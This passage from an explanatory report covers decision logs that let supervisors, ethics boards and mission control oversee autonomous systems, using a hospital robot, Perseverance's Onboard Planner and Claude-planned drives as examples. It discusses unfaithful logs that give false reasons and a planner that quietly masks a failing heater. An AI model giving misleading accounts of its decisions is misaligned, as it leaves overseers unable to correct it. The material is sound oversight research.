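# Giving a human supervisor, an ethics board and mission control access to an AI system's symbolic decision logs

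## What a symbolic decision log is and who would read it

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a delivery robot, a planetary rover or a software agent, that chooses some of its own actions. A decision log records what the system decided, the inputs and rules it used, and the alternatives it rejected. The log is symbolic if it is written in explicit terms with fixed meanings, such as named goals, rules and constraints, rather than as the numbers inside a neural network. A person who knows the terms can then check an entry line by line. Three parties might want to do so: the human supervisor who watches the system at work, an ethics board that judges its rules and conduct, and a mission control that sets its goals and plans its next tasks.

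### A sample entry

Hospitals already use delivery robots. Diligent Robotics (2026) drew on five years of work in more than 25 hospitals for the second version of its Moxi robot. Suppose a delivery robot is carrying medicine to a ward when it comes up behind a patient with a walking frame. There is room to squeeze past on the left, but the robot waits. The log entry below is invented, but existing systems and prototypes record similar fields.

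| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 |
| Goal | Deliver medicine to Ward 6 by 14:45 |
| Facts believed | Patient with walking frame 1.8 m ahead, moving slowly the same way; free floor on the patient's left 1.1 m wide; robot 0.5 m wide |
| Rules applied | Rule 12: leave at least 0.9 m between robot and patient when passing. Rule 4: meet the deadline if Rule 12 allows it |
| Options rejected | Pass on the left: leaves 0.6 m, breaks Rule 12. Turn back and take the east corridor: arrives 14:52, breaks Rule 4 |
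| Action | Wait behind the patient and look again every second; expected arrival 14:41 |
| Software version | Planner 4.2, rule set 17, people detector 2.8 |

The "facts believed" are whatever the planner treated as true at that moment, even if they were false. A fuller log would attach the evidence for each. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) did this for a simulated warehouse robot that stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. The entry linked the stop to a collision risk of 0.70, the risk to a distance estimate, and the estimate to a cluster of points in one laser scan. It also recorded that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. The hospital robot's equivalent would be "would pass if the free floor were 1.4 m wide".

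Anyone who wants to dispute the decision will look at the rules and the rejected options. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026), a design for software that picks among services to meet a user's goal, includes both. Its sample record names the chosen service and two rejected ones, the first rejected because its trust level was too low and the second because it broke a rule on where data may be stored.

Nobody can repeat or test the decision without knowing the software version. *CoreSense* (2026), a system for auditable robot decisions, puts hashes of the inputs and the configuration into every record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data change.

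Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains it, then compliance is undecidable, however many events the log holds. For example, if the width of the free floor were deleted from the table, nobody could tell whether Rule 12 really ruled out passing.

Systems also lose fields by accident. Temel counts a decision as reconstructable if the log holds the action, the alternatives and the rationale, and reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions met this standard, but the paper's own count of 23 failures gives 95.4%. Either figure mostly reflects the simulation's settings, which cut off the rationale 2% of the time and dropped the counterfactuals 2.5% of the time, so it is not evidence of how reliably a physical robot would log its decisions.

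### Records that resemble a decision log

Telemetry is the stream of measurements, such as wheel speed zero, battery at 71% and motor temperature normal. It shows that the robot is healthy but not why it is standing still. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes the same problem with software agents. Operators get figures on processor and memory use when they need what the paper calls "decision lineage", which covers what the agent observed, which action it proposed, what the policy decided, which tool ran and what the result was.

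An event log lists what happened, for example "14:32:07 stopped" and "14:32:41 moved off". Chernov tried to measure how much this leaves out by comparing a decision record with an admission-control log, an event-style log that notes whether a proposed change to a computer system passed the rules. Of six questions an auditor might ask, the admission-control log contained the answers to two and the decision record contained the answers to all six. The perfect score is unsurprising because Chernov wrote both the questions and the record format. The admission-control log's score is more informative because logs of that kind are in everyday use.

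A file called a decision log may not record the options a system rejected. Open Policy Agent, for example, is a widely used program that other software queries for rulings such as "may this user read this page?". According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, each entry can hold an identifier, the time, the input, the rules that evaluated successfully, the result and the revision of the policy. There is no field for rejected options because the program rules only on the request it receives.

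Transparency standards rank these records in much the same order. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard with a scale from 0 to 5 for the information a robot should provide to accident investigators. Recording sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs meets level 2, logging high-level decisions meets level 3, and logging the reasons for those decisions meets level 4. Level 4 requires access to internal processes of the control system that outside software cannot normally reach. The engineering body IEEE has since published the standard, which its *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists as IEEE 7001-2021.

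An after-the-fact explanation starts from a finished output and estimates which inputs mattered most to it. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. In the corridor case, they might give a high weight to the laser points near the patient. Temel objects that these methods explain one output at a time, without alternatives or sequence, while a robot's decisions depend on one another. The objection seems right, but Temel estimated the methods' scores from their design and did not run them.

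A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. *LogLook* (2026), a memory system for robots controlled by a large AI model, keeps this text separate from the system's record. After every command, the software adds a line with the command, how far the gripper is open and its height, or "not executed" if the motion planner rejected the command. The model separately writes notes on its target and plan. The software adds its line even when the model writes no notes, but that line doesn't include the reasons for the command. The model can include reasons in its notes, though they are not guaranteed to be the real ones.

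### Planners, neural networks and hybrids

How hard it is to produce a decision log depends on how the machine decides. A symbolic planner decides by combining stated facts and rules. One long-established family is belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which store beliefs about the world, goals they pursue and plans they have committed to. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) defines such a robot as M = ⟨S, B, G, Π⟩, where S is the set of possible states, B the current beliefs, G the goals and Π a library of plan templates. When an event occurs, such as a patient coming into view, the robot searches the library for a matching plan.

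A machine like this already holds the goal, facts and rules in the sample entry as data when it makes a choice, so the program only has to save them, along with the plans that failed to match. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent keeps all its earlier mental states and actions, and an algorithm, on request, picks out the beliefs and goals that account for a given action. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds a separate explainer that takes questions from an operator. The paper also suggests a dry run for "why not?" questions. The operator names an action, and the agent runs its own reasoning to find what is blocking that action.

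A neural network has no such statements to save. *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot* (Zheng, Wu and Chen, 2021) describes a detector that takes the points around a laser reading, passes them through layers up to 1,024 numbers wide and outputs the probability that the reading comes from a person. An engineer could store all of those numbers, but an ethics board could not use the resulting record, even though it would be complete, so a log of reasons has to come from an extra component.

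Zheng and colleagues' robot is a hybrid, because an explicit planner takes over once a neural network has detected the people. The planner lays out candidate paths on either side of the planned route and scores each one for closeness to obstacles, passing on the right and straying from the route. It could log every candidate with its score, but the reason the detector classified a certain shape as a person would remain inside the network. Newer robots may have more learned parts like the detector. Moxi 2.0, for example, comes with a "World Model" that learns from the whole fleet's experience.

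Designers of language-model agents have tried to keep explicit records at the point where text turns into action. Sharma and Shah propose treating the model's output as a proposal, which separate code with fixed rules allows or denies, logging a reason code. The log is a sound symbolic record of the code's decisions, but it does not show why the model made the proposal. *JARVIS* (2026), an agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards, writes down the goal, the exact plan, the expected result and the stopping condition before any action with an uncertain result. The execution software does not run the action until all of these exist, so the agent cannot later adjust its expectations to fit the outcome. For larger design choices, it also records the rejected options. However, the log does not show whether the recorded goal actually produced the plan.

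### Faithfulness

A record is faithful if it reflects what caused the decision, rather than just giving a plausible account of it. Suppose the hospital robot's maker replaces the planner with a neural network trained on recordings of older robots, and adds a module that matches each action to the best-fitting rule in the rule book. One day the network stops the robot because of glare on the floor, which often came just before a stop in the recordings. A patient happens to be walking ahead, and the module writes exactly the entry shown in the table above. The entry's facts and arithmetic are correct, but the reason it gives is false, because the robot would have stopped even in an empty corridor.

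A log entry that gives the wrong reason for an action does harm later, when the ethics board relies on it. If the board decides that 0.9 metres is too cautious and cuts the distance to 0.5, passing on the left becomes permissible, but the robot still stops because the distance rule had no part in its decision. Reading more entries will not reveal the error. Somebody has to change the stated cause, hold everything else fixed and see whether the action changes, using a simulator or a replay of the decision software on altered inputs.

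A faithful entry can still be factually wrong. If the detector misclassifies a linen trolley as a patient and this makes the planner wait, the entry "patient ahead" correctly records why the planner waited, even though no patient was there. An engineer needs that entry to find the fault.

Winfield and colleagues' draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest and relevant to the causes of an action. The working group discussed whether a plain record such as a log is enough, or whether the system should explain its action, which involves interpretation and can introduce errors. The draft asks for both, with a "why did you just do that?" function for end users at level 3 and data logs for accident investigators. The risk of such errors is small for a symbolic planner, because the rule in the log is the one the program used, barring bugs in the logging code. For a reasoning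 trace, the risk has to be measured by experiment, and the section on OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents covers the evidence.

### Observability

Even a log with no false entries may contain too little information. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by feedback, observability is the degree to which an outsider can work out a system's internal state from its outputs. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea around 1960 for linear systems, in which the state x is a list of n numbers that changes at each step by x(t+1) = A x(t), and the outsider sees only y(t) = C x(t), which corresponds to the log. The system is observable if the sequence of outputs determines the starting state. This is true exactly when the matrices C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked vertically, form a matrix of rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent.

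Suppose the robot's state consists of two numbers, x₁ for how strongly the patient's nearness pushes it to wait and x₂ for how strongly the glare does. The log records only their sum, so C = [1 1]. If neither number changes while the robot waits, A is the identity matrix and CA is also [1 1]. The stack then has rank 1, but the test requires rank 2. A robot in state (3, 1) is waiting mainly because of the patient and a robot in state (1, 3) mainly because of the glare, but both log 4 at every step while they wait.

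One remedy is to give x₁ its own field, which adds the row [1 0] to C and raises the rank to 2. Comparing consecutive entries can also help. If the glare's effect halves at each step while the patient's stays constant, CA becomes [1 0.5] and the rank is again 2. Both robots log 4 at first, but the first robot then logs 3.5 and the second logs 2.5, so the second entry distinguishes the two cases.

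Nobody computes this rank for a large language model, which is nonlinear and much larger than the system in the example. As in the example, though, the length of a log is a poor measure of what it reveals. A reader also seldom needs the whole state. Functional observability, a weaker condition from control theory, requires only that the outputs determine the quantity someone cares about. A reader can learn from the sum x₁ + x₂ how strong the push to wait is, but not the reasons for it.

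### The three readers

Which fields the log includes depends on who reads it and what they can do in response. The speeds below are rough guesses for a hospital.

| Reader | What the reader can decide | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervisor | Approve, stop or override an action | Seconds |
| Mission control | Change goals and routes, withdraw a robot for repair, plan the next work | Minutes to a day |
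| Ethics board | Judge whether rules and conduct are acceptable; demand or recommend changes | Weeks to months |

The supervisor in the corridor might be a nurse with a tablet who sends the robot round by the east corridor after all, or asks a colleague to fetch the medicine. Mission control runs the whole fleet, and its staff might notice that robots have waited in that corridor forty times this week and move the afternoon deliveries elsewhere. The ethics board would ask whether 0.9 metres is the right distance, and whether urgent medicine should ever take priority over it.

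Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during an action, and "oversight" for policy and governance work or review after the event. In these terms, the supervisor exercises control and the board exercises oversight. Mission control does some of both, since setting tomorrow's goals is control and reviewing last night's entries is oversight. They also argue that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control. The board's verdict on Rule 12 has no effect in the corridor until somebody edits rule set 17. A reader who doesn't understand the system well enough to recognise a certain kind of failure will miss it, however often they reread the log.

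Giving all three readers access to one log is a design idea, not an existing product or standard, and each case in the following sections implements only part of it. The IEEE standard is also based on the idea that different people need different kinds of transparency. In Winfield and colleagues' account, its five groups are users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. They do not include an ethics board or mission control.

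### What "real time" can mean

People often ask for real-time access to such logs, and the phrase covers three different situations.

Access before the action means that the log entry exists while the action is still a proposal. Software can check the proposal with little delay. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a filter that checks a language model's tool calls before they run and allows them, blocks them or refers them to a human. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The measured delay excludes the time a human takes to respond, so a design that refers many calls to a person will run only as fast as that person can answer.

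Access to the log during an action helps only if the action lasts long enough for a human to understand it and respond. Half a minute of waiting in a corridor is long enough. Fuel injection in a car engine, an example from Manheim and Homewood, is far too quick. Their other example is a language model's changes to complex software. Speed is only part of the problem there, because even the developers often do not know what a change will do, so watching it happen accomplishes little. The log can also have too many entries to follow. A robot that decides ten times a second, as Temel's simulated one does, writes 36,000 entries an hour, and a supervisor can follow the decision to wait but not all the entries around it.

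Access within minutes or hours of the action comes too late to change the logged decision but in time to affect the next one. Mission control does much of its reading in this period. An ethics board on its normal timetable is slower than any of the three, so a live feed would add little to what it can do.

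## Mission control: the onboard planner of the Perseverance rover

The people who run a Mars rover can read its log only after the events it records. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, according to NASA, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to arrive, and nobody can step in while an action is under way. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore sends its Perseverance rover instructions for one or more sols (Martian days, about 40 minutes longer than days on Earth) and learns the results later.

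Since 5 October 2023, software on the rover called the Onboard Planner has decided when to carry out most of those instructions. It is a symbolic planner that works with named activities, time limits and resources. It makes far more decisions than the rover can describe over its radio link, so JPL has the rover send the planner's starting conditions and recomputes the reasoning on Earth.

### From fixed times to conditions

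For its first two and a half years on Mars, Perseverance followed a master sequence, as earlier rovers had. This was a list of commands with a fixed time for every activity, every period of heating and every nap. The planner works from a plan file, which states conditions instead. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, set the two side by side for a sample day:

| Activity | Master sequence | Plan file |
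|---|---|---|
| Remote science | Start 11:54:30, clean up 13:05:38 | Between 11:30 and 13:30; expected to take 53 minutes; heat the mast and cameras first |
| Drive | Start 13:12:34, clean up 15:10:21 | After remote science; heat the drive system first; not during a radio pass |
| Post-drive imaging | Start 15:19:50, clean up 15:53:54 | After the drive; not at the same time as remote science |

The master sequence leaves 71 minutes for science that should take 53. If the science finishes on schedule at 12:47, the rover still waits until 13:12 to drive. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains that an activity that ran long could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it, so planners deliberately chose durations long enough that this happened in fewer than one plan in 100. This created a lot of idle time. *In OBP We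 Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the older Curiosity rover in which activities took on average 28% less time than planned. Idle time also drains the battery, because a rover that is awake uses more power than its generator supplies.

The old method made the records much easier to interpret, though. If the drive began at 13:12:34, it was because the sequence specified that time, and the team could treat its own plan as a good account of the day. With the planner in charge, the drive might begin at 12:55 or 13:40, and the plan file alone is not enough to explain the start time.

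### How the planner builds a schedule

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) defines each activity as a list A = ⟨p, d, R, e, dv, Γ, T, D⟩. Here p is the activity's priority, d is its predicted duration, and R is the equipment it cannot share, such as the arm. The activity uses energy at rate e and data storage at rate dv, and Γ is its draw on shared limits such as peak power. T is the set of permitted start times, and D is the set of activities it depends on.

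The planner takes the activities one at a time in order of priority. For each one, it works out which start times would satisfy each constraint separately, and then keeps only the times that appear in every list:

V = V(start window) ∩ V(dependencies) ∩ V(equipment) ∩ V(radio passes) ∩ ...

Suppose that post-drive imaging takes 30 minutes and may start between 14:00 and 16:00. The drive is expected to end at 14:20, another instrument needs the mast until 14:30, and a radio pass from 15:10 to 15:25 rules out imaging. The imaging can then start between 14:30 and 14:40, or between 15:25 and 16:00. If there were no valid start times, the planner would leave the activity out.

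The planner then accounts for heating and energy. Motors and instruments have to reach a safe temperature before use, and warming them takes longer in the cold morning than in the afternoon. Two activities that need the same part warm can share the heating if they run close together. The planner also schedules when the rover wakes and sleeps, since the battery charges only during sleep. It looks for a start time within V at which the heating fits, the total power draw stays under its limit and the predicted battery charge never drops below the minimum. If it finds one, it places the activity there and moves on to the next.

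Within a run, the onboard planner never moves or removes an activity that it has already placed. A scheduler that can do this, called a backtracking scheduler, can find schedules that this one misses. For example, the planner might place a high-priority photograph at noon, although 15:00 would have done equally well, and then have to drop a lower-priority measurement that is possible only at noon. A backtracking scheduler could move the photograph to 15:00 and keep both.

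JPL accepted this weakness because the rover's processor is slow. It runs at 133 megahertz, and *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) notes that about 90 software tasks share it. Backtracking can mean trying a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of activities. Without it, the work grows at most with the cube of that number, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025), and the team could prove that the program always finishes. A scheduling run took six seconds on average in the first year. Avoiding backtracking also makes the planner easier to explain, because it considers each activity once, in a known order. If it leaves an activity out, the reason must lie in that activity's own constraints or in what the planner placed before it.

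A plan file can hold 100 activities, but the planner considers only a limited number at a time and adds more as others finish. An activity may therefore be missing from a schedule because the planner rejected it or because the planner had not yet considered it, and a useful log has to show which.

### What triggers a new schedule

Small deviations do not need a new schedule. A separate program, the Plan Controller, checks the situation about once a second. It starts the next activity early if the rover is idle and everything is ready, and delays an activity that is not ready. If the delay grows too long, it vetoes the activity.

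The planner runs again when a new plan takes effect, when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or the controller vetoes or aborts one, and when an activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled. It also runs about once an hour while the rover is awake.

Since mission control cannot override the planner in time, it has to set limits in advance. Gaines describes several. The planner cannot move the radio passes. It operates the instruments only by starting command sequences that engineers have written, as the old master sequence did. The protective software that catches human command errors also catches the planner's errors.

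### Too many decisions for the radio link

Reich and Chien report between 5 and 55 scheduling cycles a sol, with a mean of about 16. Each cycle contains many steps. With 20 activities and seven kinds of constraint, for instance, 16 cycles would produce 2,240 lists of valid start times in a sol, before any heating or energy calculations. A full record would compete for space on the radio link with the images and measurements that the mission is meant to collect.

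JPL's solution works in four steps:

1. The rover saves a file called PlanSummary. It contains a snapshot of the entire schedule, including the state of every activity, together with the initial and final conditions.
2. The rover sends this file to Earth with its other data.
3. An engineer gives the initial conditions to a diagnostic tool called test_gen, which reruns the planner's own scheduling code on them.
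4. The tool produces a full trace of the scheduling steps. It also rebuilds the planner's forecasts of energy, peak power and equipment use.

Suppose the planner leaves the imaging from the earlier example out of the schedule. The snapshot shows the omission. The replay might show that starting at 14:30 or any later time would have satisfied every time constraint but taken the battery below its minimum. The team then knows that energy was the problem and that a wider time window tomorrow would not help.

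Replay can make a rule checkable even when the log lacks fields the rule needs. The rover does not send the rejected start times, but engineers can recover them by replay from the data it does send. They usually will not need these times, so sending them routinely would waste the rover's radio link.

### What replay requires

Replay recovers the steps the rover took only if the code is the same, the inputs are complete and the program is deterministic.

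Replaying a decision accurately requires the exact version of the code that made it, with the same settings. During testing, the team moved to a release of the flight software that contained corrections to the planner. If an engineer replayed an old decision on the corrected code, the trace could contain steps that never happened on Mars. The tables of heating times for each part matter just as much, as does the setting for how many activities the planner considers at once.

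Mission control wrote the plan file, so it already has that input. The other inputs exist only on the rover: the battery charge, the temperatures, the time and the status of each activity when the planner started. If any of these is missing, the engineer has to guess it. A guess of 52% for a battery that was at 48% could turn a rejected activity into an accepted one.

A program is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same output. Random choices would prevent this, and so would any dependence on how fast the processor ran, which is a real risk on a computer shared by 90 tasks. While the planner computes a new schedule, it avoids placing new starts in a short period ahead, so that no start time has already passed when it finishes. JPL developed a way to adjust the length of this period using, among other things, the duration of the previous run. Reich and Chien report that the benefit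 did not justify the extra code and testing, so the period is fixed. This also helps replay, because the duration of the previous run does not have to be recorded as another input.

Engineers can test a replay by comparing its final schedule with the one in the snapshot. A mismatch proves that the replay differed from the original run, but a match is good evidence, not proof, that the two were the same, since slightly different battery readings can lead to the same schedule.

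Even a perfect replay repeats any false reading the planner relied on, such as a wrong temperature. It also covers only the scheduling code, so mission control has to use the recorded times and states to reconstruct the controller's second-by-second choices to start early or wait.

### What the ground team sees

Few people on the mission need a full trace. Most work with tools for narrower questions, some used before the plan is sent to Mars and some afterwards.

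Crosscheck explains why an activity did not fit into the schedule. While writing the plan, the team uses it on a schedule produced by Copilot, a ground program with the same core algorithm as the rover. As Agrawal and colleagues describe it, Crosscheck first finds the point at which the activity stopped fitting. It reruns the scheduler with the failed activity and only the higher-priority half of the others. If the activity now fits, the cause is in the lower-priority half. Otherwise, it is in the higher-priority half. By repeating this halving, Crosscheck can search 100 activities in about seven runs.

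It then looks for the smallest set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied at once. It tests each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. Seven kinds of constraint have 127 possible combinations, but in realistic plans the smallest conflicting set never had more than three members. The search typically finds that an activity's start window does not overlap with the times allowed by its dependency on another activity. A human planner on the ground can then widen the window or move the other activity.

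Crosscheck changes the input and reruns the real algorithm, which is the test of faithfulness from the previous section. In weekly trials, future users could usually see from Crosscheck's notes what to change, though terms such as "valid intervals" confused people without a background in scheduling. Agrawal and colleagues give no figures for either finding.

The flight-software simulation, SSim, predicts how the day will go. It uses real modules of the rover's software, starts from the latest data from Mars and simulates both the activities and the rescheduling. Unlike a replay, it uses predicted temperatures and battery charge, and its activities do not last exactly as long as the real ones, so it reschedules at different times than the rover does.

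JPL originally wanted to simulate all the ways a rover's day could go. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain why the team now simulates only the most likely one. Daylight, shared equipment and the order of activities restrict what can happen, and the team has no time to prepare branching plans, so the rover will not drill on a day planned for driving.

Once data arrive from Mars, a dashboard shows how the schedule for each activity changed through the day. It can display simulated and real days in the same form. Another program, AutoRML, takes the original plan and replaces its times with those from the rover's latest schedule. Engineers call the result the "as-run" plan. It is the closest thing the mission has to a plain account of the day, and scientists and engineers can read it in the planning tool they already use. It also provides the starting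 point for the next simulation, so a mistake in the as-run plan could carry over into the next day's forecast.

All of this has to fit into a working shift, and preparing a plan takes 6.5 hours on average (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*). That leaves little time to study traces, which is a good reason to reserve replay for surprises.

Even with these tools, explicit rules and exact replay, the planner can puzzle the people who depend on it. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the mission uses three different power models and has not reconciled them. Workarounds for heating reduce the available margins in ways that users cannot see, so the rover sometimes seems to disobey the laws of physics. They write that the system looks like a "magic black box" when things go well, and that experienced operators lose confidence when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

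### Tests and flight record

The test campaign began in October 2021, when the rover had already spent several hundred sols on Mars. Engineers could therefore convert plans that the rover had carried out and see what the planner did with them. They ran most tests in software, and others on a copy of the flight computer or a nearly identical rover on Earth.

One test shows how explicit the planner's rules are. Activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. D required only that C had finished or was not on the schedule, and E required the same of D. When a tester made A fail, the planner dropped C but still ran D and E. The team wanted this behaviour for drives, where one failure should not cancel the rest of the day's activities.

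As of February 2025, Reich and Chien counted 182 completed test cases, 139 passed requirements and guidelines, and 59 problem reports from testing. Parjan and Gaines had listed 154 requirements for the first release alone, so the two counts must use different definitions. Several of the critical problems involved heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner.

The team then handed over control gradually. In its first trial on Mars, between May and July 2023, the planner ran the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities. A further trial added radio passes, sleep and heating, and in the last the planner ran a whole sol of real activities. A full rehearsal on Earth followed in August, and more than 150 staff took a training course. The first release could shift activities in time but kept their order. A later release could also reorder them and add optional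 activities if time and energy were left over.

Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols, with 10,688 scheduling cycles and 17.4 kilometres of driving. In the summary of an October 2026 talk with the same main title, Chien reports that the planner had passed 400 plans, 700 sols and 20 kilometres by December 2025.

Gaines lists five incidents in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software, and in two of them the mission lost an activity. In one, an activity was not scheduled, partly because of the software. In the other, the rover rejected a plan file that had been activated in an unusual way. Waldram uses a wider definition, which includes ground tools and procedures, and counts 25 of the 159 incidents across the whole mission. None of them made the team go back to master sequences, which it has since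 used only in special situations such as software updates and the weeks when the Sun blocks the radio link.

This is a strong record for the planner, but it is weaker evidence of the log's usefulness. The figures don't show how often engineers used test_gen, how long a replay took or how often they found the cause of a surprise by running one.

### When a good day is hard to recognise

While Perseverance's team was preparing for the change, another group at JPL spent two years studying how people on the ground should work with future spacecraft that plan for themselves. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) includes two findings about what mission control needs from a log.

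An onboard planner makes "nominal", the engineers' word for "as it should be", hard to define. With a fixed sequence, the team predicts the state of the spacecraft, and the day was nominal if the measurements match the prediction. A planner can respond to a small difference in temperature with a completely different schedule, and both schedules may be correct. Castano and colleagues therefore want operators to compare the real day with many simulated ones, and to see which activities the planner chose and why.

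Perseverance's planner is tightly constrained and rarely does anything surprising, so Hazelrig's team needs only one simulation of the likely outcome. A probe that has to react to an unexpected eruption on a distant moon could not be constrained so tightly, and its operators would probably need the larger set of simulations.

The study also warns that an autonomous planner can hide a failing part by working around it. Suppose a heater in the rover's arm is wearing out and needs 40 minutes to warm the arm instead of 25. Under a master sequence, the arm would still be too cold at the fixed start time, the activity would fail and everybody would notice. The planner instead extends the heating, starts the arm activity later and perhaps drops an optional photograph. Every log entry is correct and every important activity succeeds, so mission control may not notice that the heater is getting worse.

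To find this fault, an engineer has to compare predicted and actual heating times over many sols, because no single decision reveals it. Mission control therefore needs telemetry alongside the decision log, and somebody whose job is to look for slow changes on days when nothing went wrong.

Castano and colleagues propose a new role, the autonomy engineer, who knows both the planner and traditional operations and can translate between them. Early user studies suggested that this person helped a great deal. Perseverance had a similar role, the "OBP (Onboard Planner) Chair", who checked the planner's data, produced the as-run plan and answered questions in both planning and analysis. Waldram reports that the role lasted about six months, as intended, before other engineers took over its duties. For a planner with limited freedom, then, the expert may be necessary mainly during the transition.

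The evidence for the proposed tools is weaker. The group asked spacecraft operators to use mock-ups of the tools to run an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton for several days. It concluded that the operators could command the spacecraft and interpret its decisions with confidence. However, the paper doesn't report the number of participants, an error rate or a comparison with existing tools, and leaves the details to a companion paper. Operators can also be confident but wrong, which matters for the experiments on trust and workload in the next section. And because the mock-ups showed prepared data, the exercise could not test whether a real spacecraft would send enough data to reconstruct its decisions.

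### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance made the first drives on another planet that generative AI had planned. Anthropic's model Claude, running on Earth rather than on the rover, chose the waypoints, the fixed points along a route where the rover takes up new instructions. Human rover planners normally do this job. According to NASA, the rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

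Claude worked from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints, then wrote the commands in the language the rover planners use.

The engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables for the rover's predicted positions and possible hazards. They also reviewed the route and made small changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor, so the drivers divided the route more finely there.

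Both checks tested the plan but not the reasons for it. That may be enough for a safe drive, because a route that avoids every hazard is safe whatever led Claude to choose it. But the checks do not establish why the route passed to the left of a boulder field, or whether Claude would make the same choice on slightly different ground.

Perseverance steers between waypoints with its own navigation software, and mission control can find out why it steered as it did. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the drive of 10 December in Caspian, a tool that draws the paths the rover considered from moment to moment and helps the drivers see why it chose one over the others. The drawing doesn't show why Claude put the waypoints where it did.

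Replaying Claude's work would be much harder than replaying the Onboard Planner's. The "code" includes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. JPL could rerun the same version only while Anthropic kept it available. The inputs include every image and document that Claude received, and its own drafts and criticisms, because each influenced what came next.

Another obstacle is that language models are not reliably deterministic. A model usually chooses each word, or piece of a word, by a weighted random draw. An operator can make it always choose the most likely one, but tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how the computer groups its calculations, may still change the choice when two options are almost equally likely. One different word can then change the rest of the answer.

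test_gen yields a trace that contains the reasons for the planner's decision, because the planner decides by comparing valid start times and energy forecasts. Even an exact replay of Claude would yield only the same text and the same enormous set of internal numbers. Claude might have written that a waypoint avoids a sand ripple, but that would not establish that the ripple determined the waypoint's position.

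A complete record of the inputs is still worth keeping. For the sandy corridor, it would show that Claude had no photographs from the ground, which may be why the drivers had to refine the route. JPL could test this by having Claude plan the route again, several times with the photographs and several times without, to allow for random variation. If Claude placed the waypoints close to where the drivers put them only when it had the photographs, the lack of photographs was probably the cause.

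## Human supervisor: experiments on showing operators a machine's reasoning

Unlike mission control, which can study a rover's schedule after the drive, a human supervisor has to read the record while the decision is still open, often while doing other work, and decide whether to step in. Researchers have tested whether people in this position decide better when they can see the machine's reasons. They often do when they are choosing between two plans and the reasons shown are true. The results are much less encouraging for people who watch a mostly reliable machine for a long time, which is closer to what most supervisors do.

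### The transparency model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, a guide to what an operator's screen should show. It builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, works out what it means for their goals and predicts what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the model's three levels, illustrated here with the hospital robot from the first section.

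| Level | What the operator sees | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | Taking medicine to Ward 6; waiting behind a patient |
| 2 | Reasons, including constraints and trade-offs | Passing would leave 0.6 m, and Rule 12 requires 0.9 m |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and how uncertain it is | Arrival at 14:41, or later if the patient stops to rest |

The robot's sample log entry covers levels 1 and 2 but only part of level 3, because it gives an arrival time but no estimate of its uncertainty.

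Chen's group did not claim that every operator needs all three levels. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely outcome might be enough, although Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this. A later version of the model, in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), makes transparency two-way, on the grounds that a machine teammate also needs to understand the human.

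### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Participants had received messages with this kind of information beforehand, but not all of the messages were relevant.

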